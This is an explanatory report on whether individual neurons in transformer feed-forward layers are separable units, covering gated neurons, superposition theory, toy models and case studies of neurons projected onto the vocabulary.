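# Whether individual neurons in transformer feed-forward layers are separable units

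## What a feed-forward neuron is, and what it would mean for it to be separable

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers computes its output using thousands of hidden units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain.

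Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does in terms of its parts, and neurons are an obvious choice. If every neuron did one describable job, a researcher could understand a model by going through its neurons and correct it by switching some of them off. If instead many neurons share each job and each neuron contributes to many jobs, describing neurons one at a time would explain very little. From about 2022, most of the field held the second view and studied features learned by a separate network instead of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the papers that have reopened the question.

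### The block, the stream and the layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward layer treats every position separately. Neither layer overwrites the vector: each computes an update and adds it, so that after block $i$ the vector is

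$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention layer's update and $m$ the feed-forward layer's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. After the last block a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary.

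In the classic design, a feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, attention needs four $d \times d$ weight matrices and the feed-forward layer needs two $d \times 4d$ matrices, so the feed-forward layer has $8d^2$ of the $12d^2$ weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) likewise gives these layers' share as two thirds of all parameters. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a stream of 768 dimensions, has 36,864 neurons. Pythia 6.9B, an open model of typical size for research, has 524,288.

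Each neuron in a plain layer owns two vectors, an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. Leaving out bias terms and the normalisation that rescales the stream before it enters the layer, the computation is

$$h_i = f(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, v_i .$$

The dot product measures how far the stream vector $x$ points along $k_i$. The nonlinearity $f$ then cuts off negative values. ReLU returns zero for any negative number, while GELU is a smooth version that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The result $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the layer adds $h_i v_i$ to the stream. In this report, "neuron" means the unit whose activation is $h_i$, measured after the nonlinearity and before the multiplication by $v_i$. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the word in the same way, because authors have also used it for coordinates of the residual stream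 or of a layer's output, which behave quite differently.

### Gated layers and the two poles

Most current models use a different formula. Noam Shazeer proposed several gated layers for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and an up-projection vector $u_i$, and multiplies what it gets from them:

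$$h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, v_i .$$

Swish, another smooth relative of ReLU, applies only to the gate, so the up-projection can be positive or negative. When the gate value is large, a large positive up-projection makes the activation strongly positive, and the layer adds the neuron's output vector. A large negative up-projection makes the activation strongly negative, and the layer subtracts that vector. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, while a ReLU neuron's is never negative.

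Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B that uses both positive and negative activations. Its output vector concerns the word "when". If the residual stream contains time-related words but not yet "when", the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If both are missing, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Both signs relate to the same topic in this neuron, but they could relate to different topics in another, and a researcher who looks only at a gated neuron's highest activations may miss half of what it does.

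Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together does not change the neuron's behaviour, so which pole counts as "positive" is arbitrary. Doubling $u_i$ and halving $v_i$ does not change it either, so a raw activation of 5 in one neuron is not comparable with a 5 in another. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rank neurons by the activation's size times the length of the output vector. Small negative gate values also matter occasionally, because Swish maps them to slightly negative outputs, which reverses the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron whose behaviour depends on this reversal.

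### An exact split

Both formulas end in a plain sum with one term per neuron. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the current vector is $x = (2, 1)$, and a gated layer has three neurons. The gate here uses ReLU instead of Swish to keep the numbers round.

| Neuron | Gate vector → value | Up vector → value | Activation | Output vector | Term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) → 2 | (0, 1) → 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
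| 2 | (0, 1) → 1 | (−1, 0) → −2 | −2 | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) → 1 | (1, 1) → 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

The terms add up to $(0, 5)$, which is the stream's entire change from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 6)$. Neuron 2 is at its negative pole, and its term cancels neuron 1's contribution to the first coordinate.

The split is useful in practice. Geva and colleagues sampled 10 output vectors per layer from GPT-2, listed the 30 vocabulary tokens that each promotes most, and had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least four of them. The students tied 36.7% of those tokens to a concept. The share was 11.8% for the summed output of whole layers and 16% for random vectors. However, these figures leave out patterns made up of stopwords and punctuation. With those included, whole-layer outputs score higher than single neurons in GPT-2, at 46% against 37%. In the other model they studied,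 single neurons score higher either way. The comparison also covers only which tokens a neuron promotes, not when it promotes them.

But the exact split can't settle whether neurons are the right units, partly because other splits are just as exact. In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 3 have activations 2 and 3. We can replace these with their average and half their difference, 2.5 and −0.5, and pair them with the sum and the difference of the two output vectors, $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. Then $2.5 \cdot (1,2) - 0.5 \cdot (1,0) = (2, 5)$, which is what neurons 1 and 3 contributed together. Any invertible remixing of the neurons gives an equally exact sum, including remixings that nobody would want to call units.

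The neurons' contributions to the stream add, but their effects on the rest of the network need not. Suppose a neuron in the next block has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - s)$, where $s$ is the second coordinate of the stream. With all three neurons in place, $s$ is 6 and the later neuron is inactive. Removing only neuron 1 lowers $s$ to 4, and removing only neuron 3 lowers it to 3, so the later neuron stays inactive in both cases. Removing both lowers $s$ to 1, which gives the later neuron an activation of 2. Testing neurons 1 and 3 one at a time would therefore miss their joint effect on it.

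### Three senses of "separable"

Much of the disagreement about neurons comes from running together three properties, which deserve separate names.

A neuron is *separable in arithmetic* if the layer's output contains a term that belongs to that neuron alone. Every neuron in every feed-forward layer meets this definition, as the formulas above show.

A neuron is *separable in meaning* if one can describe it by a single kind of input that activates it and a single output that it then promotes or suppresses. For a gated neuron, one has to describe both poles or at least state which pole the description omits.

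A neuron is *separable in effect* if removing it changes one thing in the model's behaviour, whatever the other neurons do. The usual test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average over many texts, lets the rest of the model run as before, and compares the outputs. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which is one reason to prefer the average.

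Some neurons do well on both demanding tests. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that is active on French text and almost nowhere else. Setting it to zero raised the model's prediction loss on French by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. But ablating a neuron of the same kind in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron's effect can therefore be separable to a greater or lesser degree, and a neuron can have a clear description even if removing it makes little difference.

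Other neurons have a meaning but hardly any effect of their own. The same team found neurons that track facts about people, such as their gender, their occupation or whether they are alive. Ablating these neurons one by one while the model answered questions about those facts had very little effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron merely responds to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the loss, much as neurons 1 and 3 compensate for each other in the toy layer.

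The opposite case is easiest to find at the end of a model. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer whose output vector concerns the word "again". When its activation is positive, the neuron suppresses "again", often where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". When its activation is negative, it promotes "again", but on inputs with no obvious relation to the word, so half of its trigger has no description. Its effect is still fairly simple because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, no later layer can react to the last feed-forward layer, which therefore acts on the logits through a fixed linear map. Removing the neuron should remove its contribution along the "again" direction and change little else, apart from a rescaling by the final normalisation. This is an inference from the neuron's position and weights, as Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to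 later work.

### Why neurons are special axes

Every remixing of the neurons gives an exact sum, but the nonlinearity applied before the sum gives a reason to expect the neurons themselves to mean something. It acts on each neuron separately, and such an operation does not commute with rotation. For example, ReLU turns the pair $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the axes inside the layer therefore changes what the layer computes. The product in a gated layer does not commute with rotation either.

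Axes that the architecture treats specially in this way form what researchers call a *privileged basis*. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training, because features on separate neurons each get their own cut-off, while two features that share a neuron interfere with each other whenever both are present.

The residual stream has no such built-in axes. Every layer reads it through one matrix and adds to it through another, so rotating the whole stream and all those matrices to match gives the same model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation with one that does not depend on the axes. The loss barely moved from about 3.02. They also trained models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads or writes, and those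 learned as well as the ordinary model. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, inserted a single fixed rotation midway through small 12-layer models and found that quality did not depend on which of 13 rotations he used.

The output of a feed-forward layer goes straight into the residual stream, so its coordinates are no more special than the stream's. Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated the coordinates of this output as the neurons, and so tested a basis that there is no particular reason to think is meaningful.

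Real models deviate from the theory. Some coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the large values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain gradient descent in a much smaller model, and the special axes disappeared. They therefore seem to be a side effect of training, and the rotated models show that a transformer can work without them.

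None of this guarantees that each neuron has a single meaning. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh that. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave the same reasons for optimism in 2021, but reported in the same passage that they had found most neurons much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads.

### Polysemantic, distributed, in superposition

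The word *feature* has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being in French, and that definition is sufficient here. In an appendix, they distinguish three terms that writers often use interchangeably.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to exactly one. For example, one neuron in Pythia 70M is active on "factors" in "prime factors", on part of "International Covenant" and on many other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues use a different term, faceted, for a neuron that is active on things that share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They admit that the line between related and unrelated features is subjective for now, which makes monosemantic neurons hard to count.

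A feature has a *distributed* representation when the network represents it in a combination of neurons rather than in any single one. The combination may involve three neurons or a whole layer.

*Superposition* means that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has neurons. Establishing it requires counting the features, which no study of a single neuron can do. Gurnee and colleagues argue for it with an estimate that GPT-3, which has roughly five million neurons, probably has information about more people than that.

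Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one feature sets the activations to $(1, 1)$ while the other sets them to $(1, -1)$. Each feature is distributed across both neurons, so both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and a 45-degree rotation would separate the features perfectly. Superposition also does not require distributed features. A hundred neurons could represent two hundred features, with each neuron representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and each feature represented by a single neuron. The model could tell from context which feature was meant.

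A feature may also look distributed because it is a compound. If a model has one neuron for "alive", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer", it takes three neurons to identify a living female soccer player, even though each can be monosemantic.

In real models these phenomena often occur together. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one early layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other things. None of them identifies the phrase reliably, but the sum of their activations does so almost perfectly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) and the theory that grew out of it address why a network would learn such an arrangement.

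### Learned replacements for neurons

If features are distributed over neurons, one can try to recover them with a second network. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, takes a vector of activations $x$ from the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

from which it then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features at once, so that only a few are active on any given token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer.

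A *transcoder* is structured like an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its hidden layer is much wider than the original and mostly inactive. A transcoder can serve as a substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one point.

Both are approximations, and researchers have to train them separately for each model. Whatever the learned features fail to reproduce is left as an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues give this as one reason for going back to neurons, whose contributions add up exactly to the layer's output.

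## Theory and small models: why a network might mix features across neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model uses, so nobody can check directly whether it has too few neurons to give each feature its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data generated from known features, then examining the weights to see how the networks represented each feature.

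### Compressing and restoring

The simplest of these networks has to compress its input and then restore it. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into a shorter one of $m$ numbers and rebuilds the original from that:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

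Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed space, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors over all features, each weighted by the feature's importance $I_i$. In a language model, a feature's importance would correspond to how much representing it improves the model's predictions.

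Without the ReLU, sparsity makes no difference. The network keeps the $m$ most important features, places them at right angles to each other and drops the rest. An extra feature would need a direction that overlaps with others, so it would show up in the reconstruction of features that are absent. In the linear network, this interference always increases the loss by more than representing the extra feature reduces it. A ReLU removes the interference that is negative, because it sets negative numbers to zero.

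### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose there are five equally important features and only two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to space five vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors two steps apart. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are absent, the reconstruction looks like this:

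| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | With a bias and longer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two large errors and leaves the two small ones. A bias of −0.45 removes those too, and stretching the vectors to a length of 1.2 offsets the bias's effect on feature 1. However, the last column is only perfect when the feature's value is 1. A value of 0.5 would come back as 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training are a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

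Even without a bias, the pentagon's average squared error is only 0.064 when features appear one at a time, compared with 0.2 for keeping two features and dropping three. A third option, arranging four features in two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth, gives 0.067. Opposite vectors have an overlap of −1, which the ReLU removes completely, so the only error comes from the missing feature.

Errors arise when two or more features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, they largely cancel, and each comes back as 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them, comes back as 0.62 even though it is absent. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in about 2% of inputs, but this rises to 81% if each is present half of the time. The case for superposition therefore depends on features being sparse.

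### When a feature gets a dimension of its own

Training experiments confirmed this. With five features of unequal importance and no sparsity, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues studied an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, varied how often the features were present from always to 1% of the time, and trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature was either absent from the weights, the only feature represented, or represented in the opposite direction to the first. The features shared the dimension only when they were sparse and neither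 was far more important than the other. The outcome changed abruptly as these settings varied, and a calculation of the best possible loss puts the boundaries between outcomes in roughly the same places.

Which features share a dimension also depends on which ones occur together. The trained networks tended to place two features at right angles if they always appeared together and in opposite directions if they never did. If this carries over to real models, polysemantic neurons should combine unrelated features, because unrelated features rarely occur together.

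Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, apply the same reasoning to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For every expert in one layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router picks it, and grouped those features by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single coherent subject and about 16.6 for a random assignment. The experts are clearly mixed, but less than chance would produce, whereas pressure to keep related features apart should make them more mixed than chance. The result is therefore better evidence that mixing happens than that interference causes it.

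### Adding neurons

The small network described so far has no neurons in this report's sense, because its compressed space, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, which let them examine which features each hidden unit responds to. They gave this network ten features of declining importance and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss.

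| How often each feature is present | Features stored | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, which is enough for every feature, but no neuron is dedicated to a single feature. Between the extremes, the same layer contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones represent the most important features.

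As its designers point out, this network is limited because it only has to reproduce its input, and the ReLU makes that harder. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The network can show how features might be stored in a layer of neurons, but it doesn't show the neurons computing anything with those features.

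### Computing with mixed neurons

The networks described so far only store features in superposition. A stronger claim is that a layer can also compute in superposition, meaning that it can calculate more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps show why this could work. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that detects cars can add their activations and subtract a threshold that neither reaches alone, so that it becomes active only for car wheels.

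To see whether training finds such solutions, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without mixing, each feature takes two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 3%, a few heavily mixed neurons handled many unimportant features. At 0.1%, all neurons were heavily mixed.

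At the intermediate levels, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and its other features would appear only in weaker activations. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would wrongly conclude that the neuron is monosemantic.

They also worked out how some mixed neurons limit the damage from interference. One neuron reads feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight −½, and passes its activation on to $a$'s output with weight ½ and to $b$'s output with weight 2. If $a$ is 1, the activation is 2, so $a$'s output is correctly 1 but $b$'s is 4 when it should be 0. If $b$ is −1, the activation is ½, so $b$'s output is correctly 1 and $a$'s is only 0.25 when it should be 0. Nearly all the interference falls on $b$. A second neuron then subtracts enough from $b$'s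 output to push it below zero whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero. If an experimenter ablated that second neuron, $b$'s output would jump every time $a$ appeared, but the experimenter would learn little about what the neuron is for without already knowing about the first.

### How much a layer can compute

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how few neurons a layer could use for a harder task. The input has $m$ yes-or-no features, at most $s$ of them present at once, and the layer has to report for every pair whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer of monosemantic neurons would need that many neurons.

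In their alternative, each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active if at least two features in its subset are present. To detect whether features A and B are both present, a later layer averages the neurons whose subsets include both. Suppose there are 20 of these. If only A and B are present, all 20 have activation 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are present, the only active neurons among the 20 are those whose subsets also include C. If there is one, the average is 0.05. Every neuron in this layer serves many pairs, and ablating one of the 20 would change the average for A and B by only a twentieth.

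For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of $\log m$. This result requires each input feature to have its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the constructions in the paper's theorems use about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons for a single layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about $m^{2/3}$ for deep networks with a fixed $s$. (The abstract gives the looser figure of $m^{2/3}$ for a single layer too.) Errors would accumulate across the layers of a deep network, so the construction adds layers that correct them.

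These results describe how the required width grows with the number of features, and they can mislead at realistic sizes. The proof of the first result uses a width of order $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$. For 1,000 features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about 5 million, ten times as many neurons as the plain design with one neuron per pair. A better construction may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that mixing features saves neurons in a layer of any particular size.

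Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, some weighted sum of the neurons approximates the answer for each pair. This makes it more plausible that training could arrive at such a code, since training starts from random weights. But it also means that researchers can find a feature in a layer's activations that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues draw the same conclusion and warn that it may apply to many of the features that sparse autoencoders find.

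Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for a lower limit. Their argument is easiest to follow for networks that rearrange features. Suppose the same architecture has to be able to produce any reordering of $m'$ features, depending on its weights. There are $m'!$ reorderings and each needs different weights, so the weights have to hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits. For a million features, that comes to about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight this means 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix with some 1,500 neurons on each side. In general, the minimum is of the order of

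$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

neurons, and the same limit applies to computing $m'$ pairwise ANDs. They also constructed a network that computes the ANDs without error using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ neurons, which is close to the minimum.

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. Representing $m'$ features without computing anything can take as few as $\log m'$ dimensions, so the number of features a layer could hold grows exponentially with its width. The number it can compute grows at most like $n^2/\log n$ for $n$ neurons. This limits superposition but still allows far more than one feature per neuron, so it gives little reason to expect separable neurons.

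The construction also requires that only a few features be present at a time. Allowing $v$ features at once multiplies the resources it needs by about $v\,2^v \log m$. With ten features present, $v\,2^v$ alone is 10,240.

### Whether training finds these solutions

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Adler and Shavit report that follow-up work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The technique routes inputs into shared groups of neurons that act as channels for particular outputs. Other evidence from training is less clear.

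Braun and colleagues published a small network in 2025 that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces this result to a flaw in the set-up. The network's noisy residual stream mixed its inputs, which was equivalent to adding an unintended mixing matrix to the target outputs. In experiments that separated this matrix from the ReLU targets, the network's advantage over computing only 50 of the functions grew with the size of the matrix and vanished without it. The 50 neurons had been exploiting the mixing, not computing extra ReLUs.

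In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to report all pairs and limited the number of neurons to force it to use them efficiently. It learned a dense circuit, whereas each neuron in the main proof of Hänni and colleagues reads only a sparse random subset of the features. Newgas also criticises toy models from 2022 whose hidden layer is smaller than their input, because it is hard to tell whether such a network computes in superposition or merely compresses. The absolute-value network has this shape, with 100 inputs and 40 neurons, so it is weaker evidence for the elaborate schemes in the proofs. It still shows that training can produce polysemantic neurons that perform useful computation.

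### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why sharing starts where it does. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training divides a limited total among the features. At the lowest loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another no longer helps, so a bit more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature with a partial share. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that at capacity 1, and it gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the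 loss by less.

Sharing happens only if capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase instead, the best policy is all or nothing. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their input. The deciding quantity there is the kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean zero and variance one. It is high for features that are usually zero. If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share. Above 3, a feature with importance $v_i$ gets a partial share if

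$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v_i < \lambda,$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ depends on how tight the budget is. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then takes values spread evenly around zero, $k$ equals $1.8/p$. Sharing therefore becomes possible once $p$ falls below 60%. At 5%, $k$ is 36, and a feature can be up to 17.5 times less important than the threshold and still get part of a dimension.

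This accounts for the pattern in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, where important features had their own neurons and minor ones shared. But capacity doesn't depend on how dimensions line up with neurons. It stays the same if all the vectors rotate together, and so does the output of the squaring network, which is the squared length of $Wx$ plus a constant. A capacity of 1 therefore guarantees a feature its own direction but not its own neuron. The second guarantee also requires a privileged basis.

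The two kinds of network also differ in how they arrange features that share dimensions. The compression network of Elhage and colleagues often sorted these features into small groups, such as pairs and pentagons, with no interference between groups. The squaring network put them all into one large group, so each neuron mixed many of them. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture might therefore reduce polysemanticity even if the number of features stays the same.

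### Mixing by accident

The explanations so far all assume a shortage of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2024 that features can also share a neuron by accident, even in networks with neurons to spare. They call this incidental polysemanticity. In the summary given by *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), random initial weights can place a neuron near several concepts at once.

Such accidents needn't be rare. Suppose that each of 100 features ends up on whichever of 1,000 neurons happens to respond to it most strongly at the start. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share a neuron while at least 900 neurons have no feature at all. Bringing the expected number of shared pairs below one would take about 5,000 neurons, or 50 per feature.

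The cause of the mixing matters to anyone who wants separable neurons. If a network mixes features because it has too few neurons, separating the features will either make the network worse or require more neurons. If the mixing is an accident of the starting weights, a different way of initialising or training the network might remove it with little or no effect on performance or size. A polysemantic neuron looks the same in both cases, and also when a layer has merely rotated its features, as in the earlier example with two neurons and two features.

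### From invented features to real ones

Elhage and colleagues found their small networks consistent with what researchers had observed in large ones. The image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and therefore rarer. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models seemed extremely polysemantic to them, which would fit if that layer has to distinguish many rare uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. These observations fit reasonably well, but accidental mixing would also produce polysemantic neurons, and some researchers now argue that classic examples were never polysemantic.

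Predicting how much a language model mixes features requires knowing how many features it uses, how important they are and how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues list the importance and sparsity of real features among their open questions. They give a good argument that some features are extremely sparse: language models contain information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. But two years later, Hänni and colleagues considered it open whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. The one piece of evidence they mention from a real model, which they call weak, is that small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affect its output, as one would expect if the model corrects errors caused by interference.

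The toy models also assume that a feature is a direction whose meaning stays the same as the activation gets larger. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling up the activations in a layer of an image classifier. The classifier then mistook a picture of a cougar for a cheetah, although the direction of the activations had not changed. Scaling moves later neurons across their thresholds, so the same direction can have different consequences at different strengths. Cougars and cheetahs are similar, however, and Black and colleagues accept that some directions do have a clear meaning.

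Even if we knew the features, the benefit of mixing them would depend on how much computation each neuron takes. In an ordinary layer, a neuron takes the same amount whether or not it is active, so most of the computation for a neuron reserved for a rare feature is wasted. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its neurons on any given token, so reserving neurons wastes less computation, and Elhage and colleagues expect such models to have less superposition for that reason. The theory allows for anything from fully separable neurons to fully mixed ones, depending on quantities that had to be assumed.

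## Case studies: what particular neurons respond to and write

Since theory leaves the answer open, researchers have examined neurons in trained models. They learn when a neuron is active by running a large amount of text through the model and collecting the passages that produce the highest activations. They learn what it contributes by examining its output vector, which requires no text.

### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

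An output vector $v_i$ is hard to interpret as a list of numbers. But the unembedding contains a vector $e_t$ of the same length for every token $t$, and the dot product

$$z_t = v_i \cdot e_t$$

shows how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards that token. A positive activation raises the logits of tokens with positive scores and lowers those of tokens with negative scores. Computing these scores is called projecting the neuron onto the vocabulary.

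Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, give an example from layer 5 of OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters. The neuron is active on the word "weather", with or without a capital letter, and on almost nothing else. These tokens have its most extreme scores:

| Most promoted | Score | Most suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| patterns | 0.11 | antry | −0.09 |
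| conditions | 0.10 | bart | −0.08 |
| pattern | 0.10 | Weather | −0.07 |
| condition | 0.08 | Weather (after a space) | −0.07 |
| proof | 0.07 | weather (after a space) | −0.07 |

All five promoted tokens can follow "weather", including "proof", as in "weatherproof". The neuron also suppresses "weather" itself. The residual stream starts out representing the current word and must end up representing the next one, so removing the current word is useful. The fragments "antry" and "bart" have no obvious explanation.

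The projection covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. It also assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call this assumption naive in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The projection is therefore most reliable near the end of a model.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

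Geva and colleagues used both approaches to support a general account of feed-forward layers. They describe each neuron's input vector as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value that predicts what comes after that pattern. The layer's formula matches that of an earlier design called a neural memory, except that a neural memory scales its activations to add up to 1.

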